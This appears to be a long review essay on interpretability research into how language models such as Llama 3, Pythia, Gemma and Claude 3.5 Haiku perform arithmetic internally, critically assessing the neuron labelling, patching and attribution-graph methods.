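| Remainder | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | multiplication, multiples of 13 | 585, 936, 546 |
| Digit pattern | certain digits stand in certain places | addition, results with 6 in the tens place | 164, 163, 464 |
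| Identical operands | both numbers are the same | subtraction of a number from itself | 0 |
| Multi-result | the result is one of two to four unrelated values | division, results 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770 |

Some of these rules are surprisingly specific. The ten numbers that the multiples-of-13 neuron promotes most are all multiples of 13. The neuron fires when either number in the multiplication is a multiple of 13, which guarantees that the product is too.

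Suppose three neurons fire for 226 − 68, and each adds one point to the logits of the numbers it promotes. The weights are invented for illustration, and only the range from 150 to 180 belongs to a neuron described in the study. One neuron promotes the 31 numbers from 150 to 180, another the 26 numbers from 140 to 165, and a third all numbers ending in 8. Each promotes at least 25 wrong answers, but only 158 gets three points. The number 148 gets two because it is below 150, and 168 gets two because it is above 165.

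### Matching neurons to rules

To label thousands of neurons, Nikankin and colleagues needed an automatic test. For the rule "the result is between 150 and 180", it works as follows:

1. List every subtraction that fits the rule. With numbers from 0 to 300 there are 4,216.
2. Rank all subtractions by how strongly the neuron responds. For direct heuristics, multiply its activity by the logit that its output vector gives to the right answer.
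3. Take the top 4,216 subtractions from this ranking and count how many are also on the list.
4. If the share is at least 0.6, here 2,530 subtractions, give the neuron this label.

They tested every important neuron against every rule, and a neuron could get several labels. This labelled 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. They had no correct labels to compare against, so they chose the threshold of 0.6 by estimating by hand how many wrong and missed matches different values would produce.

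A score of 0.6 is stronger evidence for a narrow rule than for a broad one. About 9 per cent of the subtractions have results between 150 and 180, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.09 on a rule for that range, and 0.6 is strong evidence. But about half of all subtractions start with an even number, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on that rule, and 0.6 is hardly better. The test also gives each neuron many chances to match, since the remainder rules alone cover 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each operand and for the result.

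For multiplication the problem is worse. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so about three quarters of products are even. The test for "the result is even" therefore uses the top three quarters of a neuron's ranking. Even if a neuron responded most to odd products, these could fill only a third of that list, so the neuron would score about two thirds and pass as a detector of even results. If the test works as the paper describes it, every neuron would pass for multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues do show one multiplication neuron that matched none of their types, so their code may differ from the description. But Naganna and colleagues used the same method and threshold on a smaller set of neurons in Llama 3 8B and labelled all 733 neurons for multiplication, compared with 594 of 784 for addition and 424 of 768 for division. They also labelled every multiplication neuron in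 two smaller models.

The result also depends on which rules are on the list. Du and colleagues applied the same threshold to their 320 addition neurons, but their rules covered only single digits of the answer, such as "ends in 7", and just 66 neurons matched.

The other neurons may still carry information about the digits. Du and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activity of all 320 neurons, and it identified each digit of the result with over 90 per cent accuracy. They then used it to pick the 50 most informative neurons for each digit. To change a sum ending in 6 into one ending in 7, they set the neurons for 6 to zero and those for 7 to their average activity on sums ending in 7. This change worked 98.5 per cent of the time. The success rate was 81.4 per cent over all pairs of last digits and 68.1 per cent for the tens digit. The intervention is better causal evidence than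 a label because it produces a specific wrong answer that the researchers predicted. It also suggests that many neurons carry partial information about several digits, and that describing each neuron with one clean rule is too simple.

### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues ran two tests to see whether the labelled neurons produce the answers. In one, they took each rule in turn, set all neurons with that label to zero, and compared accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule with accuracy on 100 that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on the problems that fit, and by less on the others. They say accuracy on the fitting problems didn't fall further because some neurons fail to fire on problems that fit their rule, and because other rules that remain in place also support each answer.

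The other test started from the problem. For 226 − 68, the researchers listed all the rules that fit, such as an even first number and a result between 150 and 180, and removed the neurons that matched those rules best. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules did not fit the problem. Removing the matching neurons reduced accuracy much more in all four models, most clearly in the two Llama models.

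The labels therefore predict which neurons a given problem depends on, an impressive result for categories that the researchers drew up by eye. But the control is weak, because a neuron whose rule doesn't fit a problem will mostly be inactive on it, and removing an inactive neuron does little under any theory. A model that subtracted column by column would pass the same test if it had a separate neuron for each pair of digits, since removing the neuron for "6 minus 8" would damage 226 − 68 but not 225 − 61. The experiment shows that the neurons are selective, but it cannot show that they act independently of one another.

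To test whether two rules act independently, one could remove each separately and then both together. If each rule adds to the logit of 158 on its own, removing both should lower that logit by the sum of the separate reductions, apart from the effect of the final rescaling. If one rule depends on the other's output, the combined reduction should differ from that sum.

### Where the subtraction takes place

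A neuron that fires when the result lies between 150 and 180 depends on information about the result, so some of the subtraction has already taken place by the time it fires. A neuron can easily detect a range if the vector at "=" contains the sizes of both numbers, because it only has to weight the first positively and the second negatively. It is less obvious how a neuron could detect that the result is a multiple of 8.

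Nikankin and colleagues show sixteen example neurons, picked at random. Six are in layers 16 and 17, and five of those respond only to one or both of the original numbers. The other ten are in layers 21 to 31, and all of them have at least one label that concerns the result. The sample is small, but it is consistent with the probe results, in which the answer becomes easier to decode over the same layers. The late neurons may be taking an answer that earlier neurons have mostly worked out and making it stand out more clearly in the logits. Almost any method of subtraction could end with neurons of that kind.

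This qualifies the claim that the model combines its rules in no particular order. The votes can be added in any order, but a rule about the result can't run before the rules that supply its input. The model seems to compute features of each number first, then combinations of the two, then ranges and digits of the result. That sequence has far fewer steps than 16 layers would allow, but more than a single round of parallel votes.

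For addition, other researchers have found more structure in the middle of this sequence. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B that work in orderly groups to compute sums. This finding fits the rotation account.

### Whose categories are they?

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the five types reflect patterns that people find easy to recognise. Researchers notice stripes, blocks and diagonals in plots of neuron activity and label them as remainders, ranges and results. The 9 per cent of neurons without a label may follow rules that nobody thought of. Even labels that fit can be slightly inaccurate. One subtraction neuron is labelled "multiple of 8", but the ten numbers it raises most are all multiples of 16, which was not among the divisors in the final list.

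*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies a different task. It uses the task itself to define several possible explanations, including the correct rule, and measures how well each predicts the model's behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues tested only one family of explanations in detail. Their 91 per cent figure would be more convincing if they had also tried to label the neurons as parts of a procedure and found that fewer fit.

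In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to the digits in one column, whatever the other columns contain. To test the units neurons, they ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on 261 + 512 = 773. If the neurons handle only the units, the answer should become 573. The model gave the predicted answer in 51 per cent of additions when they replaced the units neurons, 33 per cent when they replaced the tens neurons and 68.5 per cent when they replaced the hundreds neurons.

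On this reading, the heuristics are fragments of a calculation that treats each column separately. A neuron for even results belongs to the units column, and one for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds. When Baeumel and colleagues inspected the most selective neurons for each column, the rules they found usually matched that column. They judged this by eye, though, so the objection about human categories applies here too. Their groups are also very large. On average, about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer respond to a given column, compared with the 1.5 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

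### What would have counted as an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with the vertical addition that children learn, and they treat the model's imperfect accuracy as a sign that it lacks such a method. Accuracy is a poor criterion, since a model could follow the right procedure and still make occasional mistakes. The intermediate values that a procedure needs would be more convincing evidence. In 226 − 68, the most important one is the borrow from the tens. If the model did column subtraction, some part of it would represent that borrow, and switching the borrow off would change the answer from 158 to 168. The same part would have to do this for every problem with a borrow from the tens.

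Baeumel and colleagues ran a similar test on carries in addition. They again started from 347 + 231, but this time replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity on 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries one to the tens. If the tens depended on what the units neurons had computed, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the units digit changed mostly without a carry to the tens.

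This is evidence against a method that works from right to left and passes each carry to the next column. The model could still be following a procedure that works out the carry separately, directly from the original digits, much as fast adding circuits in computers do to avoid waiting for one column after another. A model that did this reliably for all numbers would be running an algorithm with very few serial steps.

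Google's Gemma 2 9B reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, so it needs only the hundreds digit when it begins its answer. At that stage, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that shrank after a few layers, and none for the units. The tens neurons may help detect a carry. Llama 3 must produce all three digits in a single forward pass, which may be part of the reason its neurons look like a bag of heuristics.

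## How the heuristics form in training, when they fail, and whether they serve words and code

The neurons used for 226 − 68 were identified in finished models. Studying only a finished model would not reveal whether training first produced another method and later replaced it with heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues looked for an earlier method in Pythia-6.9B because its developers have published checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

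### The heuristics at different stages of training

They compared the final checkpoint, at step 143,000, with earlier ones taken every 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest at which the model did well at arithmetic. At each checkpoint they labelled the neurons again and measured what share of the final heuristic neurons already had their final label. That share rose gradually from the earliest checkpoint to the last.

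Each checkpoint also had heuristic neurons that later lost their role. To see how much these mattered, the researchers ran the circuit once with all of that checkpoint's heuristic neurons and once with only those that also appear in the final model. On average, the neurons that lasted accounted for 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution.

The researchers then tested the remaining possibility, a mechanism unrelated to heuristics. For each operator, they repeated their removal test on 50 problems that the checkpoint answered correctly, removing 5, 10 or 25 matching neurons per layer. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint.

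If Pythia had stored "226 − 68 = 158" as a fact somewhere else at step 23,000, removing the heuristics should not have erased the answer. The test therefore counts against any other mechanism that could answer the problems by itself. It is less informative about a mechanism that works alongside the heuristics. Suppose the model needs a score of 8 to produce the right answer, and the heuristics and another mechanism contribute 5 each. Removing either one brings accuracy to zero, so a researcher who removes only the heuristics would wrongly conclude that they produce the answer alone.

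Pythia is also a poor subject for this question because it is weak at addition (30 per cent right) and multiplication (27 per cent) as well as subtraction. Its 75 per cent for division is less impressive than it looks, since half of the division problems have the answer 0, which a model can get by detecting that the first number is smaller than the second.

### What could have happened before step 23,000

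The first checkpoint in the analysis, step 23,000, is 16 per cent of the way through training. By then the model had processed almost 50 billion of the about 300 billion tokens that Pythia models train on. The results don't show how the model solved the few sums it got right before that point.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they tested which of three things best predicted the model's choice: how often each name had appeared in training so far, which name came first in the question, or the true sizes. The small models they trained themselves, on text containing 0.1 per cent comparison sentences, at first favoured the name that had appeared more often. This preference peaked around step 200 and had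 faded by step 1,000. The models next favoured one position in the question, and the true sizes began to matter only after about 2,500 steps.

Two larger open models, OLMo-2 13B and 32B, went through the same phases in the same order. The first public OLMo-2 checkpoint comes several billion tokens into training, so Chan and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps of the 1B model's training. Frequency was already the best predictor within 200 steps for most of the nine comparisons they tested. The public checkpoints cover only the end of that phase.

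These results describe the models' answers, not their components, and comparing countries is a different task from subtraction. But they show that training can replace an early rule with a better one, and that this can happen before the first available checkpoint. The early rule can also last. OLMo-2 1B and 7B never got past the preference for a position, and neither did the small models when comparison sentences made up 0.01 per cent of their text or less. At 1 per cent, the small models skipped that phase. Pythia may have kept its heuristics simply because its training text contained too little arithmetic to make a better method worth learning. That would make it harder to conclude from the heuristics' gradual growth that training generally favours methods that take little computation.

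The neuron counts may also make the mechanism look less stable than it was. A final heuristic counts as present at an earlier checkpoint only if the same neuron already followed the same rule. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits for other tasks in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In the circuit it examined most closely, individual components changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Similarly, if a different neuron takes over the rule "ends in 8", the count of lasting neurons falls even though the model's method has not changed.

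### Why some answers are wrong

Llama 3 8B gets most but not all small sums right, and Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations. The bag of heuristics may be too small, so some problems match too few rules. Or the rules may exist but work badly on some problems. For example, a neuron that detects an even first number might fail to fire on 226, or it might fire but add little to the logit of the correct answer, 158.

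They tested these explanations on 50 problems that the model got right and 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, which is the opposite of what the first explanation predicts. To test the second, they added up all the heuristic neurons' contributions to the logit of the correct answer, taking into account how strongly each neuron fired. The total was slightly higher for the problems the model got right.

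With 50 problems in each group, a slight difference in averages is weak evidence. The measure also ignores support for the wrong answer. The model answers 168 instead of the correct 158 when 168 has the higher logit, which can happen either because something raised the logit for 168 or because support for 158 was weak. A better measure would be the heuristics' contribution to the right answer minus their contribution to the answer the model gave.

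Multiplication problems may also distort the count of matching neurons. If the sample drew equally on the four operators, about half of the wrong answers would be multiplications, judging by the model's accuracy on each operator. The labelling test is especially lenient for multiplication, as the previous section explained, so these problems might have more matching neurons merely because more neurons pass the test.

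Research on longer sums gives a more specific picture of how a model can have the right information and still give the wrong answer. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes one digit at a time, add three ten-digit numbers. They describe the carry into a column by a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

carry potential = (sum of the digits one column to the right) ÷ 10 + (sum of the digits two columns to the right) ÷ 100 + …

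In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The carry potential at the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives the true carry, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this potential with some random error and then rounds down. A small error doesn't change the carry when the potential is 1.51, but at 1.98 it can turn a carry of 1 into 2. The model's off-by-one errors clustered where the potential was close to a whole number. A curve based on an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate.

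The information needed for the right digit was often present in the final layer. Wen and colleagues used one probe to read the column's digit sum and another to read the carry potential, and changed the model's digit when it was inconsistent with both. This corrected 30 per cent of the wrong digits and left 98 per cent of the right ones alone. When they supplied the true carry and used a probe only for the column's sum, they corrected 69 per cent of the wrong digits. The model had mostly added the column correctly, and its errors came mainly from the carry. This resembles the second explanation for Llama's errors, except that the weakness is specific to the carry and not a general shortage of support.

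In larger models, the carrying and alignment errors that Bie and colleagues found account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes in long addition, 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. If models added using an unstructured collection of rules about parity, range and final digits, we would have no particular reason to expect such errors.

Errors in multiplication fit a collection of heuristics better, at least in one family of models. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7 per cent of the time. Only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity, so guessing would give 44 per cent. A model with a reliable rule for parity and a less reliable one for the exact digit would make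 errors like these. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68 and 70 per cent, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models. The pattern's absence in Llama 3.2 3B also makes it harder to connect the pattern with the neurons found in Llama 3.

### The same problem in symbols, Python and words

All the heuristics in the previous section were found using prompts written in symbols. If the model generally uses them to calculate, they should also be active when the same calculation appears in Python code or a word problem. Differences in accuracy between formats give some reason to doubt this. Llama 3.2 1B gets 21 per cent of a set of multiplications right in symbols, 48 per cent as word problems and 73 per cent as Python code.

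These figures come from a July 2026 study of Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models, the same study that found a heuristic label for each of 733 multiplication neurons. The study identified the important late-layer neurons separately for each format, then kept those common to all three. In Llama 3 8B, this left 733 to 803 neurons per operator. A probe could also first read the answer at the same layer in all three formats.

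The researchers tested how much the shared neurons matter in two ways. First, they kept only these neurons in the late MLPs and replaced the activity of all the others with their averages. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to bring faithfulness close to that of the full model, while multiplication and division recovered more slowly as more were kept. Second, they removed only the shared neurons. Faithfulness fell quickly, whereas removing as many random neurons had little effect.

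The labels carried over less consistently. On average, 31 per cent of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, ranging from 54 per cent for addition to 20 per cent for multiplication. This is far more than chance: shuffling the labels produced about 5 per cent for addition and 2 per cent for multiplication. Most neurons kept at least some of their labels from one format to the next.

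The most striking experiment started from failures. The researchers took a problem that the model got wrong in symbols but right in another format, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. The share of failures that this repaired was:

| Operation | From a word problem | From Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | over 97% | over 97% |
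| Multiplication | 80 to 85% | 80 to 85% |
| Division | about 90% | varied, and fell as more neurons were copied |

For addition and subtraction, copying about 50 neurons per layer was enough, while copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the model uses the same circuit for all three formats and fails in one because the circuit's neurons are in the wrong state.

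### Does the transfer repair the calculation?

The successful run has already produced the right answer, so the copied activity may contain that answer. For example, copying the activity of the neuron for results between 150 and 180 would raise the logits of those numbers in the failed run, whether or not that run had subtracted anything. A few hundred such neurons could together completely specify 158.

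Heimersheim and Nanda warn that, in general, patching in a component from an intact run can restore the behaviour even if the components that did the essential work stay corrupted, because the copied component has already received the output of every earlier component in that run. This is a serious possibility here because, for addition written in symbols, almost four in five of the study's labels on the shared neurons concern the result rather than the numbers in the question.

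Copying activity from a different problem can help separate the two readings. If activity from a correct run of 300 − 41 makes the model answer 259 to 226 − 68, the neurons are carrying in an answer. To show a repair, a researcher could copy only the neurons that respond to the first number. The model should then combine the new first number with the old second one and answer 300 − 68 = 232. Copying random neurons does not help, because they would carry neither the answer nor a repaired calculation.

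The transfer results do show that the late neurons have much the same effect on the output whichever format they were active in, since activity copied from a Python run is still useful in a run on symbols. Together with the knockout test, this is good evidence that the three formats share the last part of the computation. The earlier steps may still differ between formats, because the keep-only and knockout tests left attention and all the earlier layers intact. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses a separately located circuit to predict which individual problems a model will also solve in another format. This method copies no activity between runs, so it can't carry an answer from one run into another.

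### When the numbers get longer

An earlier workshop paper, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024), seems to suggest the opposite. Sun, Sun and Shepard kept the wording of addition problems the same and varied the lengths of the two numbers. They tested Google's Gemma 2 2B on every combination of lengths from one to eight digits, 64 classes in all, and used activation patching to measure how much each attention head mattered in each class.

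The important heads varied with the lengths of the two numbers. When both had the same number of digits, most of the important heads were in layers 14 to 17. When the second number had a single digit, heads in layers 5 and 14 stood out, and for other unequal lengths the important heads were spread through the model. Accuracy was generally higher when the longer number came first. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches between substantially different algorithms, and suggest that this may explain why it generalises badly.

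Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that the attention heads involved change with the length of the numbers. They patched only attention heads, assuming that heads manipulate the tokens while MLPs mainly retrieve facts. In Llama 3, however, heads mostly copy the numbers to the last position and MLPs do the arithmetic. Gemma splits numbers into single-digit tokens, so a longer number changes where the units digit sits relative to the other digits, and the model may need different heads just to fetch it. The model could therefore use different heads for different lengths and still add the digits in the same way.

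*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), a follow-up by the same first author, included the MLPs. It scored more than 79,000 connections in the same model by how much each mattered, then compared the rankings for the 64 classes. The number of distinct circuits depended on how similar two rankings had to be to count as the same. With a required correlation of 0.4, all 64 classes formed one family. At 0.6 there were about five families, including one for numbers of equal length and one for single-digit second numbers. As the required correlation approached 1, each class became its own family.

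Gemma's addition circuit is partly shared across lengths, with some components that matter for all lengths and others that matter only for some. These variations go with differences in behaviour, since swapping the order of the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. That would be unlikely if the model applied column addition the same way each time.

The 2024 and 2026 results can both be right. The Llama study changed the wording but kept every answer below 1,000, where each number is a single token, and it examined individual neurons in the late MLPs. The Gemma studies changed the length of the numbers and either treated each MLP as a single unit or ignored it. A model could use the same late neurons for symbols, code and words while gathering the digits differently for each length. Testing this would require comparing individual neurons on short and long sums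 in one model. For now, the evidence that heuristics are shared comes only from small numbers, where a collection of narrow rules can most easily cover every case.

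## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Nikankin and colleagues labelled Llama 3's neurons one at a time, which did not show how the output of one rule becomes the input of another. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published two papers that trace such connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One of the second paper's simplest cases is 36 + 59, which Haiku answers without writing any steps.

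### A substitute that is easier to read

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for Haiku's MLPs. It has 30 million features, and each works rather like a neuron, except that it adds fixed vectors to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one. They trained the features to reproduce what the original MLPs add to the residual stream, with a penalty for activity, so that on average only 235 fire at any token. Haiku with the transcoder in place of its MLPs is called the replacement model.

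An attribution graph is a diagram of how the replacement model gets from one prompt to one answer. Its nodes are mainly the prompt's tokens, the features that fired and the candidate answers. Each arrow between two features has a strength:

strength = activity of the first feature × weight of its connection to the second

A feature's total input is the sum of the values on its incoming arrows. For example, with invented numbers, if a feature for "6 plus 9" has an activation of 4 and its connection to "ends in 5" has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the second feature's input. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers typically delete about nine in ten nodes and then group similar features by hand. The deletion loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

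The substitute reproduces Haiku's computation imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent for Haiku's features. They add the missing part back as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. When they built a substitute for a small 18-layer research model, its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. The graphs also take attention as given, so they don't show why a head copied from one token and not another. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

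Addition is a good case for the method because the researchers could check each feature on every problem in a range. Also, if Haiku resembles Llama 3, attention does little more than fetch the two numbers.

### What a feature does on 10,000 sums

They ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activity at the "=". An operand plot shows the results as a square, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. The shape shows what the feature responds to:

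| Shape | The feature responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One stripe | the size of one number | near 59 |
| Evenly spaced stripes | the last digit of one number | ends in 9 |
| One diagonal band | the size of the sum | near 92 |
| Evenly spaced diagonals | the last digit of the sum | ends in 5 |
| A patch | the sizes of both numbers | near 36 plus near 60 |
| A grid of points | the last digits of both numbers | 6 plus 9 |

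The plots helped Ameisen and colleagues correct some mistakes. One plot showed that a "6 plus 9" feature fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. From ordinary text, they had thought it detected all sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next where it fired. It doesn't fire on 7 + 8, for example, and only 200 of the 1,000 sums in the square that end in 5 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't run this check on many other features, such as one for harmful requests, because nobody can list every possible harmful request.

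### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. On one, a feature for "add something near 57" feeds a feature for "near 36 plus near 60", which feeds "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for the last digits feed "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds "the sum ends in 5". The paths meet at features for sums ending in 95, and Haiku answers 95. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.)

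The features for pairs, such as "6 plus 9", are lookup-table features. Each maps a pair of input properties to a property of the output, like one memorized entry in an addition table.

Two such vague results are enough because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is nearer. Picking the nearest one always gives the right sum if the rough path is off by less than five. An estimate of 89, which is six too low, would give 85.

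Nothing in this scheme carries a one, because the rough path adds whole numbers and its estimate already includes whatever the units contribute.

The rough path doesn't need to be very precise either. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten is too coarse, because 40 + 60 = 100 is as close to 105 as to 95. Rounding to the nearest five is always enough, since each number is then off by at most two and the sum by at most four. There are 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, which form 231 pairs if order doesn't matter, and the ten possible ones digits form 55 pairs. A model could therefore cover every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 with 286 table entries, instead of the 5,050 needed to store each sum separately. Haiku's features overlap and are less tidy than this, but the count illustrates how much storage the split can save.

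Haiku got all 10,000 sums right. The 18-layer model got 98.6 per cent right. Its features are similar but less precise, which Ameisen and colleagues suggest may explain its errors. Errors from a poor estimate would typically be off by exactly ten, as 85 would be for 36 + 59, but so would errors from a forgotten carry.

### Why the model needs a lookup step

A feature fires when its total input passes a threshold. If it reads the two numbers separately, its input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. Suppose it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Then

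input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

because both sides add up the same four amounts. If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature also fires for a sum of 4 or a sum of 6. No feature of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Some features have to respond to particular pairs first, and a later feature can then collect all the pairs that give the same result. Ameisen and colleagues found this arrangement in the connections between features, where "ends in 5" receives input from "6 plus 9", "7 plus 8" and so on.

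### Breaking one path at a time

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also intervened on Haiku itself. They replaced the activity of a group of features with its negative. Setting features to zero instead often changes little, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

Reversing the "ends in 6" features made Haiku answer 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. The whole last-digit path weakened, while the features for "near 92" stayed mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features weakened the size path and did not affect the last-digit path. Each path can therefore fail without the other, and nobody had shown this independence for the rules in Llama 3.

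By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. Reversing the "6 plus 9" feature spread the model's answers over a range of five numbers, about the precision the rough path needs.

The changes in Haiku's answers are the strongest part of this evidence. The effect of one feature on the next is weaker evidence because it is partly built into the procedure. The researchers hold attention fixed and add the first feature's vectors directly to the stream used to compute the next feature.

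### Features or neurons?

Ameisen and colleagues see their result as extending the Llama 3 result from a "Bag of Heuristics" to a "Graph of Heuristics". Their features for single numbers and for sums closely resemble rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in single neurons. The lookup-table features and the connections between features are new.

Transcoders may not be needed to find such connections. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that ordinary neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, another common tool, and traces circuits through those neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are effectively single neurons. It compared two sets of transcoders with plain neurons, using 10 to 100 active units. One set accounted for no more of the model's computation than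 the neurons did, but the other accounted for more. Ameisen and colleagues had found a clear advantage for transcoders in their own models. It is therefore unsettled whether Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature is spread over many neurons or is close to a single neuron.

### The same feature in star tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the "6 plus 9" feature fires. It fired in a table of astronomical observations, just before the model predicted that an observation period ended at minute 45. That period began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature also fired in a business table in which costs rose by a roughly constant amount each month.

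The feature also fires in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 appeared in 1995. In the graph for one such citation, five features from the simple sums appear again. They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0, so the founding year also enters the calculation as an approximate value and a last digit.

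Suppressing the "6 plus 9" feature changed Haiku's prediction for the year of volume 36, which is evidence that Haiku calculated the year and didn't just remember it. Most of the effect came through the features for sums, not directly on the output. When the researchers replaced the feature with "9 plus 9", the prediction moved from 1995 to 1998. This swap avoids a weakness of the transfer experiments on Llama 3 in the previous section, where the copied activity may have contained the finished answer. The "9 plus 9" feature specifies only a last digit, so the rest of 1998 had to come from the computation already under way.

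This example is still a single citation, and the graphs don't show how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition or how it identifies which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave this for future work.

### When 9 is not the answer

In a longer calculation, a lookup can supply an intermediate value rather than the answer. Haiku correctly completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for "4 + 5" have two effects of opposite sign. They push the model towards answering 9, as they would if the sum were the whole problem, but they also contribute to features that use 9 as an intermediate value and lead to 27. Features for the type of expression, here a sum followed by a multiplication, favour the second effect.

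The multiplication needs the result of the addition, so the model does the two steps in sequence within a single forward pass. It can reuse its entry for 4 + 5 in other expressions, whereas a table of answers to whole expressions would need a separate entry for every combination of three numbers. Lindsey and colleagues call the graph suggestive of a general strategy, and one expression can't support a much stronger claim. The same model also combines facts in sequence when it names the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

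### What the model reports when asked

The researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced how it had produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as when it was given the sum alone, with no sign of a carry.

The reply is right that the model looks up 6 + 9, but wrong about the order of the steps and the carry. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this happens because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do the arithmetic without such guidance. That training doesn't force the model's explanations to match its method.

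Research on newer Claude models suggests why a model might be unable to report its method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies internal vectors that, averaged over a thousand prompts, make a model more likely to produce a particular word now or later. It concludes that models can report on a small set of representations, adjust them on request and reason with them, while most processing happens outside this set. When these representations were suppressed, a model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning that it did not write down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the processing outside this set to the brain circuits that adjust a person's posture. If two-digit addition is part of that processing, a model has no internal record of its method to describe and can only produce a plausible account.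 This explanation is a conjecture for Haiku, which is much older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in the study's examples.

Attribution graphs were among the interpretability tools Anthropic tried when assessing the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its February 2026 safety report on the model. But the evidence for the two addition paths comes from Haiku and the 18-layer model, and current models may add differently.

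### Is a reusable lookup table still shallow?

There is a good case that this method is a bag of heuristics. Ameisen and colleagues describe several intermediate heuristics and no coherent procedural program, and almost none of the features represent the full answer until the last layers. The lookup tables work in parallel, and the scheme doesn't extend well to longer numbers. To add two ten-digit numbers with a single pair of paths, the path that estimates the sum would have to be accurate to within five in several billion, which is nearly as hard as computing the sum exactly. A model would instead have to work column by column and find each carry some other way.

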